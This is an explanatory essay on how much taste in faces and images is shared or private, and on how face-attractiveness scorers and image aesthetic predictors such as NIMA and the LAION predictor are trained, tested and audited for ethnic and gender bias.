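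Low agreement between individuals does not prove that taste is private. Two people's ratings typically correlate at about 0.4. If each person's own ratings also correlated at only 0.4 from one week to the next, people would agree with each other as well as they agree with themselves, and all the stable part of their taste would be shared. Researchers therefore have to ask the same people twice to separate shared taste from private taste. Three groups of online raters did this, scoring the beauty of faces, unfamiliar computer-generated objects or random colour patterns. With faces, people's ratings correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.34 with other people's. With objects the figures were 0.49 and about zero, so people had stable tastes that were almost entirely private. With colour patterns both figures were close to zero, so people had hardly any stable taste, shared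 or private.

Hönekopp's raters scored faces from 1 to 7 and scored them again a week later. He then divided the variance of the ratings into shared taste, private taste and noise. If a face scores high with everyone, that counts as shared taste. If one rater likes a face more than the others do, and still does a week later, that counts as private taste. A difference that disappears in the second week counts as noise.

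| Faces | Raters | Correlation between two raters | Private share of stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 white people | 31 white people | 0.39–0.40 | 49% |
| 60 Asian, Black and white people | 31 Asian, Black and white people | 0.31–0.34 | 56% |
| 54 white people | 100 students | 0.42–0.43 | 44% |

These percentages don't account for some people giving higher scores overall. If that generosity reflects real liking, the private shares rise to 57%, 65% and 57%. It seems to, at least partly, since the more generous raters in the third experiment also looked at the faces for longer. Private taste has large effects either way. In the second experiment, the face with the highest average was at least one rater's favourite, but another ranked it 30th out of 60.

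The split between shared and private taste depends heavily on which faces are rated. When Hönekopp analysed only the middle half of the faces, by average score, the private share rose to 84%. Among the top and bottom quarters together, it fell to 35%. The amount of private taste hardly changed, but the middle faces had similar averages, which left little shared taste to measure. Most LiveBeauty faces have mean ratings around 3, so many fall in the range where the average predicts any one viewer's preferences least well.

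Two rounds of ratings also give only a rough estimate of how much taste is shared. When 19 Princeton students rated 66 faces ten times, shared taste averaged about half of the total, but the estimate ranged from 39% to 62% depending on which two rounds went into it. A difference of a few percentage points between Hönekopp's experiments therefore means little.

Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and other researchers reached a similar division on a larger scale in 2015 and used twins to find out where private taste comes from. According to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they first used the preferences of more than 35,000 website visitors to design an efficient test of individual taste. Then 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rated 200 faces. The researchers estimated that a person's preferences agree with other people's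 about 50% and disagree about 50%. Identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, agreed only a little more than non-identical twins, who share about half, which suggests that genes don't strongly shape private taste. The researchers attributed most of the differences to experiences that twins do not share, such as their friends, the media they see, and perhaps a first boyfriend or girlfriend.

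Bignardi and colleagues reanalysed these data, adding the twins' ratings of scenes and abstract images, and found a larger role for genes. Genes explained 26% to 41% of the differences in how typical people's taste was and in how generously they rated, except for how typical their taste in abstract images was, where genes explained none. Across all three kinds of image, ratings correlated at 0.64 between identical twins, 0.60 between non-identical twins and 0.54 between unrelated pairs. In both analyses, private taste is more than careless rating. It also doesn't come mainly from upbringing, so matching a panel to the public by age, sex and family background would not remove it.

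Agreement also varies with the kind of thing people are judging. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, collected preferences for faces, landscapes, the outsides and insides of buildings, and works of art, with different people judging each. They measured agreement by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, give the figures, and squaring them shows how much of a typical person's ratings the rest of the group predicts:

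| Images | Correlation with everyone else's average | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 | 72% |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 36% |
| Buildings | 0.38–0.40 | 14–16% |
| Works of art | 0.31 | 10% |

A second experiment had the same people judge both landscapes and the outsides of buildings. They again agreed more about landscapes, though their ratings of both were equally consistent. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018) reports the same order of agreement in a task where people, instead of giving ratings, pressed keys rapidly to keep their favourite images on the screen. Vessel suggests that judgements of faces and landscapes matter more for daily decisions, which leads people to value similar features.

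The exact figures are less certain than the contrast between nature and art. The correlation of 0.85 for faces is much higher than Hönekopp's data imply, perhaps because the faces differed more in attractiveness. In the twin data, people agreed more about scenes than about faces, whereas Vessel found the opposite. They agreed least about abstract images, as Vessel's participants did about art. An average score for a painting is therefore likely to predict one viewer's taste much less well than an average score for a face.

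### What an average hides

A short calculation shows how an average can be very reliable and still miss half of everyone's taste. Let S be the variance in ratings due to shared taste and P the variance due to private taste, and assume for now that people are perfectly consistent. Two people have only the shared part in common, so their ratings correlate at

S / (S + P)

which is 0.5 when the two parts are equal. The average of a very large crowd contains only shared taste, because private likes and dislikes cancel out. One person's ratings correlate with it at

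√( S / (S + P) )

or about 0.71. Averaging only 20 people leaves a twentieth of the private variance, so the reliability of their average is

S / (S + P/20)

or about 0.95. A model that matched the crowd's average perfectly would thus correlate with a typical person at 0.71. The square of 0.71 is 0.5, so half of that person's taste would remain unexplained. More raters would not help, since they only make the average a better measure of the crowd.

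Real people are not perfectly consistent, but the general formula has the same consequence. If two raters correlate at r on average, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The table applies this to panels as large as those behind the three datasets, assuming that everyone rates every face:

| Correlation between two raters | Reliability, 20 raters | Reliability, 60 raters | Reliability, 300 raters | Variance in one person's ratings that the crowd's average explains |
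|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.690 | 0.870 | 0.971 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 0.930 | 0.976 | 0.995 | 40% |
| 0.50 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 50% |

Experiments also show that average ratings can be much more consistent than individual ones. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that when the raters of a standard set of photographs were repeatedly split into two halves, the halves' average beauty ratings correlated at 0.976, but individual raters correlated with one another at only about 0.40.

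Raters' disagreement with each other and with themselves also limits how accurate a model can be. This limit is called the noise ceiling. Even a perfect model would not correlate at 1 with a panel's mean ratings, because a different panel would have given slightly different ones. Its expected correlation is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.98 for 20 raters with equal shared and private taste. For predicting one person's ratings, the limit depends on that person's self-consistency. In Hönekopp's first experiment, people's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74 on average, so a perfect model of one person would reach about √0.74, or 0.86. A perfect model of the crowd would reach only about √0.40, or 0.63, in predicting that person's ratings. High accuracy figures for face scorers nearly always refer to mean ratings, where the ceiling is much higher.

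Private taste lowers agreement more for some questions than for others. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how masculine or feminine unfamiliar faces looked correlated at 0.87 with their own repeat ratings and 0.79 with other people's, which left little room for private judgement. For ratings of how dominant the faces looked, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.37.

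The same arithmetic casts doubt on the 0.75 rule. If shared and private taste are equal, a perfectly consistent rater with ordinary taste would fail it, because she correlates with the crowd at only 0.71, or 0.72 with a panel of 20 that includes her own scores. All 20 LiveBeauty raters passed. If Li and colleagues compared them with the panel's average, pairs of raters must have correlated at about 0.54 or more on average, well above the 0.31 to 0.43 in Hönekopp's experiments. The raters may have had similar backgrounds, the practice faces may have taught them a common standard, or the streamers may have differed more in ways that everyone notices. Nobody rated a face twice, so the data cannot show how much private taste these 20 people had.

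Averaging also narrows the range of scores. Li and colleagues found that LiveBeauty's mean ratings form a bell shape around 3, which they take to reflect the real world, where most people are of average attractiveness. Averaging may cause part of that shape. If shared and private taste contribute equally to the variation in ratings, the average scores of 20 people spread only about 72% as widely as one person's scores, because a face that some raters love and others dislike ends up in the middle. Many faces that average 3 may be ones people disagree about.

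### Standards that change

A mean rating also reflects the time when it was collected. A model trained on SCUT-FBP5500 learns what 60 people thought in or before 2018, and its predictions will keep reflecting their views until someone collects new ratings and retrains it. The best evidence on how quickly standards change comes from fashion. *Cultural evolution of beauty standards* (Boucherie, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compiled 793,199 records of fashion models' work in advertising, magazine covers, fashion shows and editorials from 2000 to 2024. It found that the fashion models became more diverse while the typical body stayed the same.

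Boucherie and colleagues found in a 2025 preprint that the proportion of models who were not white rose from 13% in 2011 to 44% in 2024, while blonde hair and blue eyes became less common. Body size changed much less. The spread of measurements roughly doubled, but mainly because the industry hired a few plus-size models, who made up about 1% of the total in 2024. Female models in the US had an estimated body fat of about 18%, against 38% for American women aged 16 to 29, and that gap did not close in two decades.

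These records show whom the industry hired, not whom people find attractive, and the measurements are of bodies rather than faces. Still, Germine counts the media among the experiences that may shape taste in faces, so people who grew up with the magazines of 2024 might rate the same photographs differently from people who grew up with those of 2005. Developers can find out only by asking new raters to score old images.

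## Models that score faces

A model trained on a dataset's mean ratings can score millions of faces, so its errors and biases can affect far more people than a panel of 20 or 60 raters could judge.

### From photograph to score

Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, used a now-standard method to build two face scorers, one from the ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 and one from the ratings in MEBeauty. They first ran a face detector, a program that locates the face in a photograph. They then cropped the photograph to that area and added black borders to make it square without stretching the face. Anyone the detector misses gets no score. The detector found no face in 2,015 of the 86,744 other photographs they ran it on.

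A neural network then turns the crop into features, the numbers that determine the score. Hamel and Busch used ResNet-152, a 152-layer network already trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, starting from the colour values of the pixels, and the last stage describes the face in 2,048 numbers. Nobody chose these features and most have no name, unlike the 13 features of paintings that the Caltech researchers chose and could name.

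The third step is to predict the mean rating. Hamel and Busch replaced the network's final layer, which sorted objects into categories, with one that outputs a single number. That number is a weighted sum of features, like the one for paintings, except that training can adjust the features as well as the weights.

The last step is to make the error as small as possible. If p is the predicted score for a face, m its mean rating and n the number of faces, the error is

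mean squared error = Σ(p − m)² / n

Hamel and Busch first adjusted only the weights of the new layer, then also those of the layers closest to it. They trained on two thirds of the faces, used two ninths to decide when to stop, and kept one ninth for the final test.

Squaring the errors penalises large misses heavily, so when the features leave the rating uncertain, the guess with the lowest expected error is close to the average. As a result, a well-fitted scorer whose predictions correlate with the ratings at 0.75 spreads its scores only about 75% as widely as the ratings. This narrowing adds to the one already caused by averaging the raters' scores.

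### From measured distances to neural networks

The first face scorers used features that researchers designed by hand. The scores from the model in *Facial Attractiveness* (Eisenthal, Dror and Ruppin, 2006) correlated at about 0.6 with people's mean ratings. Kagian, Dror and colleagues then worked on a better model. *A Humanlike Predictor of Facial Attractiveness* used photographs of 91 young white American women, which 28 people had rated from 1 to 7.

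Their software marked 84 points on each face and calculated the distance between every pair of points and the slope of the line between them. This gave 6,972 measurements for each of only 91 faces, and predictions from the best of these correlated with the ratings at no more than 0.26. The researchers therefore condensed the measurements into 90 combinations that kept the differences between the faces. They added eight other measures, covering hair and skin colour, skin smoothness and asymmetry. To test the method, they left out one face at a time, fitted a weighted sum to the rest and predicted the missing rating.

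The predictions correlated with the mean ratings at 0.82. A typical rater's scores correlated with the average of the other raters at only 0.67, so the program predicted the group's view better than most raters did. It was less accurate than a second panel would have been, since the averages of two halves of the panel correlated at 0.92. Kagian and colleagues also found that the program's ratings were closer to everyone else's, on average, than any human rater's were. They took this as a sign of humanlike judgement, but a program trained on averages should end up in the middle of the group, because its ratings don't reflect any one person's taste.

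More surprisingly, the program reproduced preferences that nobody had trained into it. Composites of 50 faces scored 3.94, against 3.33 for the faces that went into them, which matches people's liking for average faces. Next Nature's *software that spots female beauty* (2008) quotes Kagian as saying that people make aesthetic judgements but "cannot define exactly how they do it", which is Polanyi's point about tacit knowledge.

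Neural networks have since replaced most hand-made measurements. Li and colleagues designed one for LiveBeauty that combines three estimates. The first comes from a network that also draws on a face-recognition system. The second uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to measure how well the photograph fits five sentences, from "a photo of a person with bad attractiveness" up to "perfect" attractiveness. The third uses the face's features to refine those sentences. Li and colleagues trained CLIP on the panel's ratings, which raised the correlation between its ranking of the faces and the panel's from 0.38 to 0.92. The complete system reached 0.925, only slightly better than the 0.907 of an ordinary object-recognition network that they retrained on the same faces.

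### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar faces

These figures come from tests on faces from the same collection as the training faces, scored by the same raters. When Li and colleagues tested their system on other collections, its rank correlation fell from 0.925 to 0.640 on MEBeauty and 0.615 on SCUT-FBP5500. The ordinary network fell further, to 0.535 and 0.478. Predicted scores also differ more from the raters' scores when the collection changes. Hamel and Busch's scorer trained on SCUT-FBP5500 had a typical error of about 0.36 points on that dataset's five-point scale, while their scorer trained on MEBeauty had a typical error of about 0.67 on SCUT-FBP5500 faces.

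*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) compares three scorers with new human ratings. The researchers trained one network on SCUT-FBP5500 and another on MEBeauty. The third scorer, SwinFace, learned from photographs of celebrities to estimate the probability that a person would label a face "attractive". For the human ratings, 550 American adults rated 1,374 faces, some photographed and some made by image generators. Each face received about 20 ratings.

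| Scorer's training ratings | r on held-out faces from the same dataset | r with the new American ratings |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| MEBeauty | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Celebrity labels (SwinFace) | not given | 0.51 |

The scorer that did best on its own dataset did worst with the new raters. Alvero and colleagues had chosen it in advance as their main measure and required a correlation of at least 0.50. Because it fell short, they relied on the human ratings for every claim about what people find attractive.

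The scorers also agreed only moderately with one another, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51. Suppose that the SCUT-FBP5500 and MEBeauty scorers both estimated a single quantity called attractiveness, and were as accurate everywhere as on their own datasets. If their errors were unrelated, their scores would correlate at 0.92 × 0.75 = 0.69. Two similar networks would probably make some of the same errors on the same photograph, which would raise the correlation further. The actual correlation is well below 0.69, so at least one assumption is wrong.

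The gap could have at least two causes that the usual test, on held-out faces from the same dataset, would not detect. If the best-rated people in a dataset tended to have professional portraits, a network could score the lighting and do well on that test, but it would fail on photographs from elsewhere. The raters could also differ. The SCUT-FBP5500 panel was in China, and a scorer can predict its own panel very well and still disagree with 550 Americans.

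The new test was also harder in some ways. The American raters saw oval crops without hair or clothing, and more than half of the faces came from image generators. Alvero and colleagues suggest that scorers trained on photographs may miss what makes recent generated faces appealing, but they did not test this. Random noise in the new ratings probably explains little. Even if two raters' scores correlated at only 0.2, the average of 20 raters would have a noise ceiling of about 0.91.

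A model can also get a high test score because the test is easy. SCUT-FBP5500 contains only Asian and white faces, photographed from the front, while MEBeauty covers six ethnic groups with fewer than half as many photographs. Li and colleagues found that every method they tried did worse on MEBeauty than on SCUT-FBP5500. Yet the scorer trained on MEBeauty agreed best with the American raters.

Some researchers respond by combining scorers. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, averaged four models trained on three sets of ratings. The four did about equally well on real photographs, and the combination beat each of them on generated faces. Combining scorers helps when they make different mistakes, but it can't remove a bias they all share. On the generated faces in Alvero and colleagues' study, the SCUT-FBP5500 scorer ranked white faces first and the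 MEBeauty scorer ranked Korean faces first, but all three scorers in the study put Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three places.

### Testing two scorers for ethnic bias

Hamel and Busch expected the MEBeauty scorer to be fairer because it was trained on a wider range of faces. Their first test, distributional parity, requires the predicted scores to have the same distribution in every ethnic group. Their second, error parity, requires the same of the errors, meaning the predicted score minus the mean rating. A scorer that gave one group lower scores than another would fail the first test even if the raters had done the same, but it would fail the second only if it departed from the raters more for one group than for another.

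They first gave each scorer the other dataset's faces, after converting all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results for the SCUT-FBP5500 scorer on MEBeauty's faces. Subtracting the mean error from the mean prediction gives the raters' averages.

| Ethnic group | Average from MEBeauty's raters | Average predicted score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
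| Black | 0.52 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Indian | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.59 | 0.66 | +0.07 |
| White | 0.62 | 0.65 | +0.03 |

Only 2 of the 15 pairs of groups passed the first test, and 3 passed the second. The raters gave Black faces the lowest average, and the scorer rated them higher than the raters did, so most of the gap between Black and white faces was already in the ratings. By contrast, the raters gave Asian and Middle Eastern faces nearly equal averages, 0.58 and 0.59, but the scorer put Middle Eastern faces ahead by 0.10. That gap came from the scorer, which had seen no Middle Eastern faces in training. Part of it could reflect the preferences of the SCUT-FBP5500 panel, because the error compares a scorer trained on one panel with the ratings of another.

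In the reverse test, the MEBeauty scorer gave SCUT-FBP5500's Asian and white faces almost the same average score, 0.593 and 0.588. Because the raters had scored the white faces slightly higher, the scorer overrated the Asian faces by 0.072 and the white faces by only 0.038. Equal average scores therefore don't show that a scorer's errors are equal across groups.

Hamel and Busch then ran both scorers on FairFace, a collection of Flickr photographs balanced across seven ethnic groups. Of the 21 pairs of groups, only 1 passed distributional parity with the SCUT-FBP5500 scorer and 2 with the MEBeauty scorer. These low pass rates exaggerate the bias, because with more than 84,000 faces a statistical test can detect a tiny difference. On the scale from 0 to 1, the group averages differed by at most 0.045 with the first scorer and 0.038 with the second. The published test statistics imply that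 ethnic group accounted for about 2% of the variation in the faces' ranks.

The two scorers also favoured different groups. East Asian faces had the highest average under the MEBeauty scorer and the third lowest under the other. Hamel and Busch conclude that such models may amplify society's biases, but FairFace has no attractiveness ratings, so we can't tell from it whether the scorers exaggerated people's preferences or merely repeated them. The groups may also differ in age, lighting or pose, even though the number of faces is balanced.

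A small gap between groups' average scores can matter a lot when only the top scores count. On real photographs, Alvero and colleagues found that their MEBeauty scorer rated white faces 0.38 standard deviations above Black faces on average. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and a platform sets a cut-off that 1% of Black faces pass, about 2.6% of white faces would pass it.

### The Beauty.AI contest

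An online beauty contest made the issue public in 2016. Youth Laboratories, a company based in Russia and Hong Kong, invited people to send selfies to Beauty.AI, where software would pick the winners. The organisers presented attractiveness as a matter of health, writing on their website that "healthy people look more attractive despite their age and nationality", Inverse reported.

The Next Web's *The first AI-judged beauty contest taught us one thing* (2016) lists five programs that the contest used instead of a face scorer of the kind described above. One scored wrinkles relative to a person's age group, another looked for pimples and pigmentation, and a third measured symmetry. A fourth compared how old people looked with their actual age. The fifth scored people by how closely they resembled models of their own racial group, and Digital Trends reported that this program's database also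 included actors. Each measure builds in a view of what beauty is, although none required anyone to rate the entrants.

In a beauty contest judged by AI, 36 of the 44 winners were white, according to Quartz's *When artificial intelligence judges a beauty contest, white people win*. Motherboard's *Why An AI-Judged Beauty Contest Picked Nearly All White Winners* (2016) reported that six were Asian and only one had visibly dark skin. Alex Zhavoronkov, the contest's chief science officer, told Motherboard that the training data held too few examples of some groups. Konstantin Kiselev, the company's chief technology officer, gave the example of the wrinkle program, whose database had many more white people than Indians. Kiselev also blamed publicity. About 75% of the entrants were white Europeans, 7% came from India and 1% from Africa.

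The entry figures make the list of winners, on its own, weaker evidence of bias. A random draw from a pool that was 75% white would produce 33 white winners on average, and 36 or more about one time in five. It would usually include no more than one African. Nobody can check this precisely, because reports of the number of entrants range from about 6,000 to 600,000 and the rest of the pool is not described.

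The organisers' own admissions are better evidence. Zhavoronkov said that the programs sometimes discarded selfies of dark-skinned people when the light was too dim. Those entrants lost before any program had assessed their faces, so better publicity would have brought in more entrants without stopping the programs from discarding their photos. This was also a plain technical failure, because the software did not measure what its designers wanted it to.

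### The "Attractive" label in CelebA

SwinFace's celebrity labels come from CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of about 10,000 celebrities. Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong released it in 2015 with 40 yes-or-no labels for each picture, including "Smiling", "Male", "Big Nose" and "Attractive". *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) records only that "a professional labeling company" assigned them. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) points out that the documentation gives little information about who the labellers were or how they settled unclear cases. Unlike a mean rating, which comes with a number of raters, the "Attractive" label has no such figure, and it forces every face into one of two groups.

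Some of the labels are unreliable. Researchers had people relabel the 40 attributes for *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), and only 12 reached 95% consistency, while 3 were at the level of chance. The photographs also show famous people, so a labeller may be responding to more than a face. *Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022) suggests that the humour and personality of a celebrity's character may make the celebrity seem attractive.

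CelebA's "Attractive" label became a routine prediction target for researchers who wanted to show that a method makes software fairer. The dataset was large, free to download and already labelled by sex, and the "Attractive" label was split very unevenly between women and men. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022) reports that 67.91% of the women in the training photographs had it, but only 27.93% of the men. A researcher could therefore train a classifier, show that it treated women and men differently, and measure how far a new method reduced the difference. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists 16 fairness papers that used CelebA, though not all of them predicted this label.

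Few of these researchers wanted to predict beauty. In *Fairness GAN* (2018), the label stood in for a decision such as whom to hire. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) went further, using an invented hiring manager who considers people qualified if they are attractive or wear both heavy makeup and lipstick. This deliberately unfair example works as a test of a method. But the methods usually aim to equalise the rates at which women and men receive the label or are misclassified, and researchers can pursue either goal without asking what the labellers were rewarding.

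Park and He grouped CelebA's labels other than "Attractive" into bundles that tend to occur together. One combined youth, makeup and smiling, and another combined signs of age, facial hair, larger body size and neckties. Women received the "Attractive" label more often overall, but moving from the youthful bundle to the older, more masculine one lowered a woman's odds of receiving it much more than a man's. In models they trained to predict the label, signs of larger body size counted against women but were neutral or slightly favourable for men. A method that gave both sexes the label equally often could leave this double standard in place.

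### Errors of prediction and faults in the standard

A predicted score is the mean rating a panel would give plus the scorer's error, and both the panel's standard and the error can be unfair to a group. A developer accused of building a biased face scorer may reply that people are biased and the scorer only reproduces their judgements. The MEBeauty ratings give this some support, since the raters themselves scored Black faces lowest, but the reply does not distinguish unfair ratings from unfair errors.

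The reply covers only the second problem, and it depends on the first being small. A high overall correlation cannot show that it is, because the correlation would barely change if a scorer wrongly took half a point off every face in a group that made up 2% of the test set. Developers would have to report the errors for each group, on photographs like those the scorer will meet in use. Hamel and Busch's scorers failed that test when the two datasets were swapped.

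A model's estimate of what people think of a face reflects the views of the particular people who supplied its labels. A scorer trained on ratings from a panel in China and one trained on celebrity labels can score the same face differently, and both can accurately match their sources.

Even a scorer that predicts the right panel's ratings almost perfectly for every group would reproduce the panel's prejudice. That would make it an excellent instrument for a sociologist who wants to measure lookism, but an employer or platform that used it to choose between people would carry the prejudice into every decision. Hume required good judges to be free from prejudice, but nobody tests a rating panel for that. Training on more photographs of dark-skinned people would reduce prediction errors without changing the panel's standard. An accuracy test cannot find a fault in that standard, because it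 treats the panel's ratings as correct.

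## Models that score photographs and art

An aesthetic predictor learns from mean ratings, as a face scorer does, so a high score shows only that a picture resembles those its raters liked. For many of the best-known predictors, most raters were members of a photography contest website. Developers have since used these predictors to grade billions of pictures of every kind.

### From photographers' rules to contest votes

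Two research groups in Pennsylvania began this work in 2006, according to *What Does it Take to Cross the Aesthetic Gap?* (Goree, 2021). Ritendra Datta and colleagues collected more than 3,000 pictures from photo.net, whose members rated one another's photographs. They wrote programs to measure properties such as colourfulness and how well a picture followed the rule of thirds, which advises photographers to place the subject a third of the way across the frame. They then trained a classifier to separate high-rated pictures from low-rated ones. Yan Ke and colleagues used DPChallenge, a website where photographers enter themed contests and vote on the entries. They divided its pictures into "professional" and "amateur" by rating and measured edges, colours and blur.

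Hand-made lists of features were slow to compute and always left something out, so researchers moved to generic descriptions of images and then to neural networks, which needed far more examples. In 2012 Naila Murray, Luca Marchesotti and Florent Perronnin released AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis), which contains more than 250,000 DPChallenge photographs and the votes from 1 to 10 that each received. The average photograph has about 210 votes, ten times as many as a face in LiveBeauty. Researchers usually tested models by having them sort AVA's photographs into good and bad, and the best accuracy rose from 67% in 2012 to 91.5% in 2019.

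Goree doubts that this progress has much to do with beauty in general. The pictures labelled "high quality" in such research are overwhelmingly landscapes and flowers with strong colour and obvious emotion, so a model can become very accurate on AVA by learning one popular style. Candid photography and photojournalism can be beautiful without strong colour or obvious emotion.

The votes also depended on the contest. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that DPChallenge members judged how good an entry was for its theme, so a 6 in one contest need not equal a 6 in another. Entries on unpleasant themes such as fear tended to get lower votes. A model trained only on the average votes may therefore learn to score frightening pictures as bad photographs.

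### Predicting every vote

NIMA (Neural Image Assessment), which Hossein Talebi and Peyman Milanfar published in 2018, predicts all the votes instead of their average. For each photograph it outputs ten numbers, the shares of voters who would give it a 1, a 2 and so on up to 10. Suppose that ten people vote on each of two photographs:

| | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
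| Votes for photograph A | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Votes for photograph B | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

A model that predicts only the mean is right to give both A and B a 5, even though nobody feels strongly about A, while half the voters like B and half dislike it. A would suit an editor who wants a cover that offends nobody, and B would suit a gallery that needs a few enthusiastic buyers.

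NIMA learns the difference because its training penalises the distance between the predicted votes and the real ones. This measure, the earth mover's distance, is the average number of points by which votes would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. In its simplest form it is

distance = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

where P(k) and Q(k) are the predicted and real shares of votes at score k or below, and the sum runs over the scale. If a model predicted A's votes for photograph B, its mean would be exactly right but its distance would be 2.8 points. The measure also respects the order of the scores, so mistaking a 9 for an 8 costs less than mistaking it for a 2.

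Murray and colleagues found that AVA photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional, for example in their technique. Ranking by the mean puts such pictures below competent ones that most people mildly like. NIMA's predicted votes could identify these pictures, but users often reduce the votes to a mean. *XPASS-Vis* (Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing a version of NIMA on 129 people's ratings of art, fashion and landscapes. The model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with one person's ratings. Models that also learned from 100 of that person's own ratings reached up to 0.47. Even the full set of predicted votes would show only that an audience is divided, not which side a given viewer is on.

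### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

Perhaps the most influential aesthetic predictor comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes free datasets for training AI. Its founder, the German schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, built the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor on his own in 2022. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, first turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. A small network of linear layers, which amounts to a weighted sum of those numbers, then predicts how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10.

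Schuhmann needed ratings only to set the weights, and he took them from three sources:

| Training set | Images | Share | Raters | Average ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 60% | DPChallenge members | 210 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 34% | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1.2 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 pictures from the web | 6% | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1.5 |

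Taylor and colleagues describe the DPChallenge voters as mostly western photographers, based on the site's language and who used the internet from 2002 to 2012. In the second set, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of the ratings.

The number of ratings matters as much as their origin. Hayashi and colleagues found that individual ratings of art, fashion and landscapes agreed at 0.19 to 0.24. If agreement among the predictor's raters was about 0.2, an average of 210 votes would have a reliability of 0.98, compared with 0.2 for a single vote. For about 40% of the pictures, the score was usually one person's vote, but training gave them the same weight as pictures rated by 210 people.

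### Which pictures score highly

LAION used the predictor to filter LAION-5B, its collection of 5.86 billion links to captioned images. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored 4.5 or more. About 625,000 of those, or roughly one in 1,900, scored 6.5 or more. Researchers commonly treat 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image, so Taylor and colleagues compared images that scored above and below it.

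They first counted words in captions. For each term they calculated

PMI = log( share of captions with the term at 6.5 or more / share of captions with the term in the whole 1.2 billion )

which is above zero when a term is more common at the top than chance would predict. The terms "woman" and "women" had the highest value of any they tested and appeared in 15,706 of the top captions. Men were under-represented, and so were LGBTQ+ people. The top set had 102 captions with "gay" or "gays", 20 with "lesbian" or "lesbians" and none with "non-binary". Captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to be in it, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims less likely.

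Captions are an imperfect guide to what pictures show. Searching captions for "white" also finds white dresses and white walls, and photographers may not mention that a sitter is white. The counts also don't show whether scores reflect the subject or the way people photograph it. If pictures of women are more often posed portraits, a predictor that rewards posed portraits would produce the same result.

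One way to separate them is to alter the picture. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made the skin in 210 real photographs of faces lighter or darker in small steps, changing nothing else. On average, the LAION predictor scored the unaltered photographs near the top and gave lower scores as the skin became lighter or darker. Changing the brightness of the rest of the picture lowered scores about as much, so the predictor seems to penalise alteration more than any skin tone. The same test on 54 computer-generated faces had suggested a strong preference for darker skin, which did not appear with real faces. This is good evidence about skin lightness, but it doesn't explain the gap between women and men.

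The audit's second test used 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 3,284 scored 6 or more, and 97% of them came from five departments, the first five in this table:

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 21% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 8% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 4% |
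| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 4% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 0.7% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0% |

Those five departments hold 45% of the images, so their size does not explain their 97% share. Taylor and colleagues see an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, western tastes. None of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored 6 or higher, whereas about 80 would have done so at the museum's overall rate.

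The table also supports a simpler explanation, mentioned by Taylor and colleagues, that flat pictures score higher than photographs of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts did almost as badly as the African, American and Oceanian works. At the European rate, 6,191 works would produce only two scores of 6 or more, so it is unsurprising that the African, American and Oceanian works produced none. Japanese woodblock prints made up 60 of the 177 images that reached 6.5, and Hokusai alone accounted for 32. The predictor may therefore have no specific bias against African art. But filtering a collection by its scores has the same effect as if it did, because it removes almost all of a tradition that consists mainly of carving, metal and cloth.

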